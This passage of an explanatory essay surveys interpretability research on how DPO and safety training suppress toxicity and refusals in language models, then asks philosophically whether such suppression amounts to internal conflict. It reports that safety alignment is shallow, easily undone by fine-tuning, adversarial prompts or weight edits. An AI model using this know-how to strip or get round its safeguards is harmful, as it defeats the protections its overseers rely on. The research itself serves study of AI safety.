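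On average, training changed the edited direction 2.9 times as much as a random direction. But in the fully edited models, this change was nearly at right angles to the pattern the edit had removed, so refusal returned without the original weights that wrote along $d$. The edit had left the earlier layers' machinery for recognising harmful requests largely in place, and training may have connected it to a new output. Glass and colleagues did not trace the new route, which they say could reuse existing circuits or involve new ones. They also did not test whether removing $d$ again would stop the recovered refusals. Their result shows that a behaviour can return without its original mechanism working again.

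Some kinds of suppression hold up better than others under further training. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. They found that suppression lasted longer when reinforcement learning also trained the model to recover from partly written bad answers than when the model was fine-tuned on good answers with supervised learning. After 18,000 further examples of insecure code, the rate of harmful answers was under 2% with the first method and 14.8% with the second. However, supervised fine-tuning lasted longer against a narrow cheating habit in the smaller Qwen3-4B. The researchers had themselves trained both unwanted behaviours into the models, so the results may not apply to tendencies from pretraining.

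### From counting letters to chat models

In the wrapper experiments, the counting networks kept their old abilities when they were fine-tuned at learning rates far below those of pretraining. Developers usually fine-tune chat models at such low rates too. The story models add some evidence from natural language. Ordinary post-training is therefore unlikely to erase most of what a base model can do.

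The evidence for small, localised wrappers is less likely to apply to chat models. In the counting networks, these wrappers appeared when the fine-tuning data allowed the network to solve the new task by slightly adjusting an old ability. A chat model goes through several stages of training on thousands of kinds of request, and there is no reason to expect one simple adjustment to work for all of them. A wrapper spread over every weight matrix, like the change DPO made to GPT-2 medium, would be much harder to remove by pruning a few neurons.

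The study also counts a network as having a capability if a linear readout at some layer gives the right answer on the relevant inputs, regardless of how strongly the network tends to use that capability. By this definition, a chat model could keep the ability to write abusive text without any tendency to do so in ordinary conversation. The counting networks have no equivalent of this tendency, because a special token specifies which task to perform. Experiments on them can therefore show that a pretrained ability survives fine-tuning, but not that it still competes with a chat model's new behaviour when nothing in the prompt calls for that ability.

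## How training holds back toxic and unsafe output

GPT-2 medium often continues a provocative opening with abuse, so training has a spontaneous behavior to suppress, which the letter-counting networks lacked. Lee and colleagues traced how DPO changed this behavior, down to single neurons. Later studies tested their explanation on newer models, and others examined how chat models come to refuse dangerous requests.

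### What DPO changed in GPT-2 medium

Lee and colleagues collected the 128 value vectors with the highest cosine similarity to their toxicity probe. To test whether such vectors affect the output, they subtracted one of them, the swear-word vector in layer 19, from the last layer while the model generated text. Average toxicity on the 1,199 provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.305.

They then trained the model with DPO on 24,576 pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences. In each pair, the preferred continuation was the model's most likely one, and the rejected one was a toxic text they generated using the probe. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs and reduced toxicity to 0.208. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is higher when a model predicts worse, rose only from 21.7 to 23.3.

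Training hardly changed the weights, with every parameter keeping a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. High similarity for a whole matrix is weak evidence that the individual vectors in it are unchanged, but the toxic key and value vectors each kept their directions too, so the value vectors still promote the same words.

Lee and colleagues had the original model and the DPO-trained model each write 20 tokens after every prompt, and the toxic vectors' average activations were lower after DPO. They also took 295 prompts that had made the original model produce a particular swear word and estimated the word's probability after each layer. The MLP blocks that had raised this probability most raised it far less after DPO.

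The activations fell because DPO shifted the residual stream. If $h$ is the old state just before a toxic neuron's MLP block, $h + \delta$ the new state and $k$ the neuron's key, then

$$(h + \delta)\cdot k = h\cdot k + \delta\cdot k.$$

A shift $\delta$ that points away from the key lowers the activation without changing the key. The bypassed model in the worked example had the same form.

The shift comes from tiny changes to many value vectors in earlier layers. Most of these vectors moved in the direction opposite to $\delta$, but they still shift the stream along $\delta$ because idle neurons in GPT-2 have slightly negative activations, which reverse the sign of what their value vectors contribute. If a value vector moves by $-\epsilon u$, where $u$ is the direction of the shift, and the neuron's activation is −0.1, its output moves by $+0.1\,\epsilon u$. Three layers contain more than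 ten thousand neurons, and ten thousand such changes move the stream by $1{,}000\,\epsilon u$, although no single vector has changed by more than $\epsilon$.

Training leaves the toxic vectors intact but bypasses them, so the prompts that used to activate them now activate them less. Lee and colleagues suspect that the penalty for departing from the reference model keeps the changes small and widely spread. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty, which might explain why the letter-counting networks developed localised wrappers instead. Lee and colleagues did not test this idea.

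Lower activations do not show how much of the drop in toxicity comes from the toxic neurons, because the shift $\delta$ stays in the residual stream after those neurons and may also lower the scores of toxic words directly. This direct effect would be opposition.

### Neurons that push less and neurons that push back

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, used activation patching to measure how much of DPO's reduction in toxicity comes from toxic neurons. They applied DPO with the same 24,576 preference pairs to GPT-2 medium, Gemma 2 2B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Then, in each original model, they set chosen neurons to their average activations after DPO. If those neurons were responsible for the whole effect, the patch would lower toxicity as much as DPO had.

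Patching the 256 neurons most closely aligned with a toxicity probe produced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium, 16.5% in Mistral, 3% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. The toxic neurons therefore account for a minority of the effect even in GPT-2 medium, where Lee and colleagues found them.

DPO slightly changed the activations of neurons throughout the network. Between 52 and 58% of them wrote less along the toxic direction afterward and the rest wrote more, so the net reduction is the difference between two large totals. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that wrote less into four groups, by the direction of their value vectors and the sign of their activations before DPO.

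A neuron's contribution to toxicity is its activation multiplied by the projection of its value vector onto the probe. Two negative numbers make a positive one, so a neuron whose value vector points away from toxicity still promotes it slightly when its activation is negative. The signs show what DPO did to each group:

| Value vector points | Activation before DPO | Contribution before DPO | Change after DPO |
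|---|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity | Positive | Promotes toxicity | Promotes it less |
| Away from toxicity | Negative | Promotes toxicity | Promotes it less |
| Towards toxicity | Negative | Counteracts toxicity | Counteracts it more |
| Away from toxicity | Positive | Counteracts toxicity | Counteracts it more |

Yang and colleagues distinguish the groups mainly by the direction of the value vector, but the sign of the whole product matters more for telling bypass from opposition. Judged by that sign, the neurons in the last two rows oppose toxicity, and DPO strengthened that effect.

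The researchers patched the groups one after another to measure how much each one matters. The table converts the resulting toxicity scores into shares of DPO's total reduction.

| Neurons patched so far | GPT-2 medium | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity, positive | 41% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| Plus away, negative | 98% | 62% | 63% | 12% |
| Plus towards, negative | 105% | 74% | 85% | 41% |
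| Plus away, positive | 121% | 94% | 117% | 85% |

The shares can exceed 100% because the patch leaves out the neurons that DPO made more toxic. In GPT-2 medium, the two groups of neurons that promote toxicity less after training reproduce nearly the whole effect, so the bypass account still holds there if it includes many more neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same two groups reproduce 12%, and most of the effect appears only when the patch also includes the neurons that counteract toxicity. Training therefore seems to work more by opposing toxicity in the larger model than by bypassing it.

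The order of patching affects these shares, and Yang and colleagues did not report results for patching the groups in reverse order. In Llama, the opposition to toxicity is spread across about 117,000 neurons. These neurons already counteracted toxicity after pretraining, and DPO strengthened that effect.

Small changes to many neurons can lower toxicity at least as much as DPO does. Yang and colleagues took the models before DPO and shifted the activations of 55% of the neurons by about 1% each, in whichever direction lowered toxicity. This matched DPO's toxicity score in Llama (0.241) and produced lower scores than DPO in the other three models, although the models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences matched the original text slightly less well. They conclude that pretrained harmful capabilities are "merely thinly masked".

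These results depend on using a single probe direction for toxicity. When the researchers used three directions in GPT-2 medium, one neuron could promote toxicity along one direction and counteract it along another. Neurons then no longer fit into the four groups, and promoting toxicity less could no longer be cleanly separated from counteracting it.

The location of toxicity also varies. *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (Beniwal and Singh, 2026) compared internal states on toxic and neutral prompts in five models of 1 to 3 billion weights. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the differences were concentrated in the first MLP layers. A separate gradient-based test pointed to layers 19 to 23 in Llama 3.2 3B. The study did not compare base and chat models, but its results give reason to doubt that other models have toxic neurons at the same depth as GPT-2 medium.

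### A weight change that responds to unsafe requests

Chat models also learn to refuse dangerous requests, which may contain no toxic words. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied this in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, using small transformers and an artificial language. Each input pairs an operation with some content, and the combination determines whether it is safe. In English, "design a bomb" is unsafe, but "design a cycle" and "provide the history of bombs" are not.

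The networks learned the language first, then learned to follow instructions, and finally went through safety training, which taught them to answer every unsafe input with one fixed "null" token. The researchers compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and unlearning as methods of safety training. They repeated some measurements on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and the chat versions of both, using 500 ordinary instructions.

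After safety training, the MLP outputs for safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters, most clearly in the deeper layers. The Llama chat models showed the same separation. In the artificial setting, the unsafe cluster also became much narrower. Its largest singular value made up about 62% of the sum of its singular values, compared with 12% for the safe cluster.

To explain the clusters, Jain and colleagues examined $\Delta W$, the change that safety training made to the first weight matrix of the MLP block. Activations from unsafe inputs had large projections onto the main input directions of $\Delta W$, while those from safe inputs had projections close to zero, so the change has almost no effect on ordinary requests.

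Where $\Delta W$ writes its output matters too. Most of it goes in directions in which the old matrix writes almost nothing. A small example has both properties:

$$W_{\text{old}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Let the second input number be 1 for unsafe requests and 0 for safe ones. A safe input $(x, 0)$ gives $(2x, 0)$ before and after training. An unsafe input $(x, 1)$ gave $(2x, 0)$ before training and gives $(2x, 3)$ after. Later layers can use the second output number as a signal to refuse.

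Jain and colleagues describe this as projecting unsafe inputs into the null space of the weights, but they measure the null space of the transposed matrix, which contains the output directions that the old matrix leaves unused. This does not mean that the network discards unsafe inputs, though their wording could suggest it. In the example, the old output $2x$ remains beside the new signal. By contrast, when a small change reversed the matrix's sign, the change and the old weights wrote to the same axis. In a real network, a nonlinear step after the matrix mixes the old output with the new signal, so the old computation may not continue unchanged.

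If the MLP's hidden layer is four times as wide as the stream, as in GPT-2 medium, the old matrix leaves at least three quarters of its output directions unused, so even a random change would fall mostly among them. It is more informative that ordinary instruction fine-tuning wrote far less into the unused directions than safety training did.

The researchers also tested the causal effect of the weight change by scaling it, using weights of the form $W_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\Delta W$. Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 mainly changed behaviour on unsafe inputs. Raising it above 1 made supervised fine-tuning, the weakest of the three methods, more robust without harming performance on safe inputs.

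Safety training also made the output less sensitive to small changes in an unsafe input and more sensitive to changes in a safe one. This is expected if the answer to an unsafe request no longer depends on its details. The old computation may have stopped running on such requests, or it may still run while later layers use the refusal signal instead. Jain and colleagues did not measure which of these happens, so their results fit bypass, reuse and opposition.

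The artificial task is easier than real refusal, which has to suit the request, because its null answer is fixed. A weakness of the Llama comparisons is that they use finished chat models, so the differences from the base models include everything else that post-training changed.

### Change concentrated in the first tokens

Safety training can also affect some parts of an answer more than others. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) observed that refusals begin in nearly the same way. On 330 harmful instructions, the Llama 2 7B chat model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases.

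They then gave the base models a refusal opening and let them continue. Without the opening, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions and Gemma 7B to 85.4%. With one of five short refusal openings, the rates fell to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama and between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma. Pretraining had already taught these models that a text that begins with a refusal usually continues as one. Post-training could therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than how its answers begin.

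To test whether post-training does this, the researchers ran each chat model and its base model on the same harmful answers and computed the KL divergence at each token position. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on, where the chat model predicted the next token much as the base model did. This fits the large early gap that Minder and colleagues measured in Gemma 2 2B.

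Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the training data. Human writers rarely begin an answer harmfully and then refuse, so supervised fine-tuning includes few such examples. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and once these nearly always start with a refusal, few harmful openings remain to penalise.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds a gradient-based explanation that applies to both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. A token's probability $p$ responds to a small change in its score at the rate $p(1-p)$. The rate is 0.25 when $p = 0.5$ and about 0.01 when $p = 0.99$. After "I cannot", the rest of the refusal is already likely, so its tokens produce small gradients and training changes their probabilities little.

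More recent training methods affect tokens further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a version that presents the training pairs in stages. Averaged over three models, suppression of the tokens between positions 20 and 100 in 200 unsafe answers was 3.3 for standard DPO and 9.0 for the staged version. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains reasoning models to use their reasoning for safety, and finds that KL divergence from the base model is high throughout the answer on safety data but low on general data. The shallow pattern of 2024 is therefore partly a result of how developers trained those models.

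However, a difference in output distributions does not show that a model is holding back harmful content. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) counts the tokens to which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. The most frequent ones are punctuation, formatting and other structural tokens rather than harmful words. The paper interprets them as base-model preferences that training failed to remove. But the aligned model already gives these tokens a lower probability, so the list is at least as strong evidence that training changed style. Some of the KL divergence on harmful texts may also come from this change in style.

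A chat model may also still represent a text as harmful while continuing it, much as Laubrock's models represented information about authorship that their answers did not use. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn partway through an answer and examined the model's internal states at those tokens. The longer the answer, the more easily a linear classifier could use these states to separate harmful answers from harmless ones. The states at the answer's own tokens gave a much weaker signal. However, the available evidence does not show that the harm feature steers the model away from continuing the text.

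### The search for a safety subspace

Safety training has proved easy to undo, and even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken it. Some researchers therefore hoped to find a subspace (a limited set of directions in the model's weights or internal states) that is specific to safety, so that developers could protect it during later training.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for a safety subspace in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights. Their candidate subspace consisted of the strongest output directions of the weight difference between each base model and its aligned version. They then trained the aligned models further on either mathematics problems or harmful examples and measured how much of each new weight change lay in the candidate subspace.

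The share was about the same for both kinds of training. Keeping only the part of a change inside the candidate subspace had a larger effect on both harmfulness and mathematical skill than keeping an equally large part along random directions. Removing the subspace from a mixed update reduced both. The strongest directions of the alignment change seem to be ones along which any training has a large effect.

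To look beyond these candidates, they compared the main directions of different updates with an overlap score,

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\lVert Q_1^{\mathsf T} Q_2 \rVert_F^2}{\min(k_1, k_2)}.$$

The columns of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are the $k_1$ and $k_2$ main output directions of the two updates, and the numerator is the sum of the squared entries of the product. The score is 1 if one set of directions contains the other and 0 if the two are perpendicular. The harmful update overlapped most with the mathematics update. If safety had its own subspace, the harmful update should have overlapped strongly with the alignment update, since the two change safety in opposite ways. The results were similar for a model whose safety training used only DPO.

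The researchers also compared internal states and found that those for two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those for a set of mathematics problems. They conclude that safety is entangled with general learning and cannot be linearly separated from it.

That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. If two sets of 100 directions share 99, the overlap is 0.99, so a difference in one important direction would barely change the score. Arditi and colleagues found a single important direction for refusal, which carries similar information in base models. The results of Jain and colleagues are also compatible with a high overlap, because they concern which inputs activate the weight change, while the overlap score compares the directions in which changes write. Ponkshe and colleagues do provide good evidence against a large block of weights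 or states that serves only safety.

Even the refusal direction is not purely about safety. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared refusals of unsafe requests with refusals of questions that a model cannot answer, such as questions about invented people. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts on the same topic. Each set has an unsafe request, an unanswerable question, and two prompts that are nearly identical to these but that the model should answer. They computed a direction for each kind of refusal by subtracting average states, as Arditi and colleagues had done.

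They did this in the chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and in copies they had trained further to refuse. At the layer where the two directions were most alike, they had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79. Son and colleagues also report that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto the line halfway between them, but this adds no evidence because it follows from the cosine $c$ as $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$. Their probes are an independent check. A classifier trained to recognise safety refusals also recognised knowledge refusals with 80 to 86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals recognised safety refusals with only 58 to 63% accuracy, not far above guessing.

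The parts specific to each kind of refusal emerged mainly in the upper layers, where safety refusals aligned with features for policy and harm. Ponkshe and colleagues had found nothing specific to safety when they averaged their comparison of states over layers at 65 to 90% of the network's depth. The difference may be partly due to the prompts. The later study paired each refused prompt with a near-copy that the model should answer, so subtracting one from the other removes the topic and leaves the refusal. Ponkshe and colleagues' mathematics problems and toxic statements differ in almost everything, which makes a small safety component hard to find.

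## When suppression would count as internal conflict

Yang and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B suggest that post-training can oppose a pretrained tendency as well as bypass it, because most of the drop in toxicity in that model depended on neurons that counteract toxicity. Neither these opposing neurons nor an abusive reply is enough to show that the model is in conflict with itself, or that the pretrained tendency wins such a conflict when the model is abusive.

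### From leakage to conflict

An argument from leakage to internal conflict has five premises:

1. *Persistence.* A tendency of the base model still exists in the chat model.
2. *Activity.* The tendency is active on the occasion in question.
3. *Opposition.* Distinct machinery pushes the output the other way on the same occasion.
4. *Balance.* The output depends on which push is stronger.
5. *Motive.* Both pushes qualify as motives, such as desires, and not just as computations.

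If the conflict is supposed to continue while the model behaves well, the activity premise has to hold on ordinary prompts, not only on the prompt that produced the lapse.

A chat model's lapse into base-like text doesn't even show that the pretrained features persisted. Glass and colleagues found that refusals could return after fine-tuning even though the weights that had originally produced them stayed edited out. Base-like text could similarly come from mechanisms that post-training built or altered.

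A lapse can also happen by chance. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, distinguishes the probability distribution a model has learned from the text that a program samples from it. If a chat model gives an abusive reply to some prompt with a probability of one in 100,000, a million runs of that prompt will contain about ten abusive replies. Up to the first word that differs, the model's internal states are the same in every run. If there is a conflict, it is equally present in the polite runs, so the abusive replies result from sampling rather than from a shift in the conflict.

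### Plato's argument for parts of the soul

The classic argument that internal conflict implies distinct parts is in the fourth book of Plato's *Republic*. Socrates starts from the principle that one thing can't do or undergo opposites at the same time, in the same respect and in relation to the same thing. He then considers people who are thirsty but refuse to drink. They are both urged to drink and forbidden to, so the urging and the forbidding must come from different parts of them. Socrates calls the part that forbids reason and the part that urges appetite.

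He defends the principle against two apparent counterexamples. A man who stands still while waving his hands is not both at rest and in motion, because one part of him rests while another moves. A spinning top is at rest with respect to its axis and in motion with respect to its circumference.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Ethics and Politics in The Republic* lists three ways one soul can have opposing attitudes without breaking the principle. The attitudes can occur at different times, even in quick alternation, which is how Thomas Hobbes explained mental conflict. They can concern different things, as when someone wants both champagne and a martini. They can also belong to different parts of the soul, and only this third way gives Socrates the division he wants.

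The possibility of alternation matters for chat models because they write one token at a time. An answer that opens with a refusal and then gives the harmful instructions anyway may involve no opposition at any single token. Refusal may dominate at the start and have little influence thirty tokens later, as expected from the shallow safety training that Qi and colleagues describe. To meet the principle's conditions, both pushes must affect the same choice while the model computes the same next token.

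The encyclopedia also notes that the principle shows where a division must exist but not what the parts are. Scholars disagree about whether Plato's parts are conceptual, like subsets of a set, or more like independent agents. In a language model, the division need not be between what pretraining made and what post-training added. For example, the neurons that counteract toxicity in Llama 3.1 8B already did so before DPO, which only strengthened their effect.

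Socrates also criticises the saying that an archer's hands push the bow away and pull it closer at the same time. He thinks it would be better to say that one hand pushes and the other pulls. But the example also shows that parts can oppose each other without being in conflict. The archer's hands are distinct, they act at once in opposite directions, and the position of the bow depends on both, yet the archer is not in conflict because both hands serve one aim. The same may be true of a network in which a later layer corrects an earlier layer's overshoot.

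Leontius, another of Socrates's examples, is in conflict because he notices corpses at a place of execution and wants to look at them, but is also disgusted at the idea. He covers his head for a while, then gives in, runs up to the bodies and curses his own eyes. Someone who sees a leaked reply as the base model breaking out is treating the chat model as having conflicting wants, like Leontius.

Philosophers have also denied that both sides of such a struggle belong to the mind. A note to Paul Shorey's translation of the *Republic* cites René Descartes, who held that the soul is a unit and treated its supposed lower part as the body. On that view, a struggle can meet every premise except the last, because one side is a bodily mechanism rather than a motive.

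### Three cases

The table applies the first four premises to three ways a chat model could hold back an old behaviour on ordinary prompts in the assistant format.

| Case | Persistence | Activity | Opposition | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An intact feature that ordinary prompts never trigger | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| A counterweight that cancels an active feature | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds if the output tracks the difference |
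| A policy that answers differently in different contexts | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails |

In Lee and colleagues' explanation of GPT-2 medium, features are bypassed, meaning they stay intact but are not triggered. The model is like a man who turns down water because he isn't thirsty, which takes no self-control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) separates standing desires, which have no role in a person's psyche at the moment, from occurrent ones, which do. Ben has a standing desire if he wants new skates for months but hardly thinks of them. Someone who gets up to make breakfast can still have an occurrent desire to stay in bed if his thoughts keep returning to bed. A bypassed feature is at most like Ben's desire for skates.

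An unusual input, such as the stronger message in the worked example, can activate the bypassed feature and bring the old behaviour back. The shift that post-training introduced still lowers the activation, but it competes with the old tendency only in the sense of making it weaker, as half a glass already drunk would make the man less thirsty. It doesn't push against what remains of the tendency.

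Suppression comes much closer to the conflict in Plato's thirsty man, who wants to drink but holds back, when chat training leaves a pretrained feature's push on the output in place and adds an opposing one. Both pushes are then present at once, and the output depends on the difference between them. The only open question is whether they count as motives.

Someone who swears with friends but never at work usually feels no struggle in either place. Similarly, one of Jain, Kirk and colleagues' small networks counted b's after one task token and a's after the others. A chat model could also have a context-dependent policy, polite inside the chat template and blunt when it continues raw text. A lapse would then mean that the model had treated a chat as another sort of text. Mixed contexts are harder to classify. If a user pastes an angry forum thread into a chat and asks for a reply, the prompt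 may trigger both politeness and bluntness, and whether they oppose each other would again have to be measured.

### When a push counts as a motive

The motive premise is easier to satisfy on some philosophical accounts of desire than on others. On the simplest account in the encyclopedia's entry, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that bring it about. An opposed feature that pushes towards hostile replies might meet this definition, but so would a stutter, since a person who stutters is disposed to do so without wanting to.

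Most defenders of this approach therefore add beliefs to the definition, so that desiring something means being disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. GPT-2 medium's swear-word vector does not come close to meeting this definition, because it promotes the same few words in every situation. A broader tendency towards hostility might meet it, and a researcher could test this by blocking insults and swear words in the output. If the tendency amounts to a desire to hurt, the model should find other ways to do so, such as polite mockery. It should even prefer a courteous reply in a story where courtesy would hurt the other person more.

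Dennis Stampe's objection to the refined account applies to base models. A nervous tennis player may believe that serving in a certain way will make him double fault, and this belief may cause him to serve that way. He is disposed to do what he thinks will lead to a double fault, but he doesn't want one. A base model generates text by sampling from its predictions, so when it predicts an abusive continuation, it is likely to produce one. Its disposition to produce abuse is therefore poor evidence of a desire for abuse.

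Some philosophers define a desire as a state whose function is to produce action. Pretraining shapes features for predicting text, whereas preference learning rewards one output over another. The learned restraint may therefore fit this definition better than the pretrained tendency it opposes. These theories usually concern biological functions, however, and it is an open question whether training confers functions of the same kind.

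On other theories, neither side of the conflict would be a desire. Timothy Schroeder identifies desires with the mechanisms that drive reward-based learning. A chat model's weights are normally fixed during use, so on his account its features would not be desires while it is talking to users. Interpretationists treat a desire as a state of the whole organism that others attribute to it based on its behaviour. On their view, no group of neurons has desires, and evidence of conflict would have to come from what the whole model does. Lin recommends using words such as "belief" and "desire" only for carefully specified functional roles. A claim of internal conflict would then have to state which account of desire it relies on.

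Saying that a chat model gave in against its better judgment is a stronger claim still. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) gives Donald Davidson's three conditions for such an action. The agent acts intentionally, believes that an alternative is open, and judges that the alternative would be better, all things considered. Plato's thirsty man does not meet these conditions if he refuses the drink, so conflict can occur without weakness of will.

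R. M. Hare denied that such actions are possible. He thought that a person who says "I know I ought to do otherwise" either can't do otherwise or means only that most people would say he ought to. The example of a person who quietly takes a second helping of dessert counts against Hare, because people do seem to give in calmly and knowingly. But his reading could be true of a chat model. If the model insults a user and then apologises, it may apologise because its training text and post-training taught it that assistants do so. The apology is therefore little evidence that the model judged the insult to be wrong when it produced it.

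Davidson later thought that weakness of will makes most sense if the mind has partly independent sub-systems, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Weakness of Will*. This resembles the picture of a base model and a chat model inside one network. The notes also describe someone who doesn't want to wake a baby but sneezes and hits the light switch, which is not weakness of will because turning on the light was not intentional. A lapse that happens only when an adversarial prompt drives a feature far outside its normal range may be more like the sneeze than like weakness of will.

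### Extinguished responses in animals

Trained responses can return after further training has suppressed them, and this is well studied in animals. A rat that hears a tone followed by a shock soon freezes at the tone alone. If researchers then play the tone many times without the shock, the freezing fades. This fading is called extinction, and exposure therapies for fear and trauma rely on it (Plas, Tuna and colleagues, 2024, *Neural circuits for the adaptive regulation of fear and extinction memory*).

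The Rescorla–Wagner model, a classical theory of learning, predicts that extinction erases the association between tone and shock. *The computational nature of memory modification* explains why researchers now widely reject this prediction. The response can return with time alone (spontaneous recovery), after the animal receives the shock again without the tone (reinstatement), or when the animal goes back to where it first learned the association (renewal).

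Rewarded actions also return after extinction. Bouton, in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, reports that extinction weakens these actions without erasing the original learning. It adds inhibition specific to the context, which in his experiments is a set of test boxes with its own location, smell, look and feel. *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment* cites renewal in humans, rodents and pigeons as evidence that at least one component of extinction is inhibition tied to a context.

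The chat template could be such a context for a language model. If post-training resembles extinction in this respect, base-like behaviour should return more easily outside the chat format. Its return would be evidence that the old association persisted, but can't show whether that association was active while the behaviour was absent. Even the survival of the old memory is inferred from the return of the response, as *Retrieval-Dependent Mechanisms Affecting Emotional Memory Persistence* makes explicit.

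*Hippocampal ensembles regulate circuit-induced relapse of extinguished fear* reports experiments on the nucleus reuniens, a part of the thalamus that helps to suppress extinguished fear. Silencing it brings the fear back. Infusing a drug into the hippocampus before fear training eliminated the animals' memory of the place and prevented this relapse. In another experiment, the researchers labelled the hippocampal neurons that were active during fear training, and reactivating them after extinction brought the fear back. In a third, they labelled the neurons active during extinction, and reactivating these blocked the relapse that silencing the nucleus reuniens would have caused.

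These are causal tests of two groups of cells with opposite effects on the same response, which is more than most model diffing studies provide. They don't show that the old memory is active in a calm animal. The researchers hypothesize that the nucleus reuniens inhibits retrieval of the fear memory. If so, the memory would be idle when the inhibition works. *Prefrontal-hippocampal interactions supporting the extinction of emotional memories* proposes a similar account, in which the brain stops retrieval of the original experience. This can be incomplete, so parts of the experience may remain available to revive the fear. In the six-way classification, this looks like a bypass that another brain region actively maintains.

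Measurements in the amygdala, a region central to fear, are also consistent with extinction bypassing the fear memory instead of erasing it. In *Extinction-restraint intervention eradicates fear memory encoded in BLA engram cells*, three shocks after extinction made mice freeze at the original signal again, and cells that had been active during fear training became active again.

Some old associations may not survive intact. *How Fear Memory is Updated* describes evidence that the cells for fear increasingly overlap with those for extinction as extinction proceeds, which suggests that some fear cells become extinction cells. The equivalent for features would be rewriting. The sea slug *Hermissenda* may be a case of erasure. After researchers pair light with rotation, it moves towards light more slowly. According to *Behavioral and neural bases of extinction learning in Hermissenda*, extinction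 reversed this, and the learned response did not return with time or after renewed exposure to the rotation. The researchers conclude that the memory was gone, at least in its original form. They did not test a change of context, so the evidence for erasure is incomplete.

The parallel is weakest for the motive premise. Few people doubt that fear motivates a rat, so researchers can study extinction without first showing that the old association is a motive. Applying the parallel to a chat model would require separate evidence that the suppressed feature is a motive.

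### Objections and the image of the mask

One objection is that competition proves too much. A language model gives every possible next token a score $z$, and the log-odds between two tokens are the difference of their scores:

$$\log \frac{p(w_1)}{p(w_2)} = z_1 - z_2.$$

Competition between candidate words is not enough to count as internal conflict, because it occurs whenever a language model, including a base model, outputs one word rather than another, such as "Paris" rather than "London".

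The opposition premise should require more than rivalry. An identifiable mechanism has to work against the old tendency where that tendency is active. In the worked example, the alternative reply is 2 points ahead even in the base model, before the old feature adds anything, and that lead is ordinary rivalry. The −6 that post-training adds in the opposed model could count as opposition, but only if it appears when the old feature is active. If it also appears on requests for recipes, it is a general preference for polite text. The motive premise is a further safeguard, since nothing suggests that the scores for "Paris" and "London" reflect two motives.

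Another objection is that the base model is a past stage of the chat model, not something inside it, just as an adult who was once a shy child doesn't have a shy child inside him. Only one network runs when a user sends a message, and post-training has already changed that network.

The objection is right about the occupant, but the five premises don't require one. They require a particular tendency that has survived, as an adult's old shyness can survive and work against a wish to speak up. The objection does rule out describing the base model as a single character that wants to get out. A base model continues polite letters politely and angry threads angrily, so "base-like behaviour" covers many tendencies, and we can infer little about the others from evidence that one is opposed.

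Lin raises a third objection, to the idea that post-training is a removable filter on a neutral core. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so they produce a different policy rather than adding a filter to the old one. The pretrained model wasn't neutral either, because its training text already reflects particular norms and omissions.

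Lin's main example is the censorship of political topics in DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model. In the official app, filters on the company's servers can interrupt or overwrite replies on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. These filters are separate from the model, so when one overwrites a reply, the conflict is not internal to the network. Other censorship is in the weights. Independent groups have reduced it by fine-tuning on factual answers, or by finding and removing the parameters most associated with it, and they report that the model's other abilities largely survived. Lin concludes that the censorship is a substantial but partly editable part of the learned policy.

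Shared weights are evidence against a detachable mask, but one set of weights can still implement two components with opposite effects. For example, some neurons promote toxicity and others counteract it. Researchers could also partly remove DeepSeek-R1's censorship by editing the model, which suggests that some of the censorship was functionally separable. We can't tell from these edits whether an older answer was still active underneath.

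The opposing view treats chat training as a mask over the base model, which Dumas and colleagues suggest model diffing could study without first explaining the whole system. The comparison is partly right, because many pretrained features survive post-training and much of the change in older chat models was concentrated in the first few tokens of an answer. It fits less well with features that post-training has reused, or with changes in the lower layers. A mask can also cover something without opposing it, so the comparison is at least as compatible with a bypassed tendency as with an opposed one, and accepting it would not settle the activity premise.

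### An experiment that would show opposition

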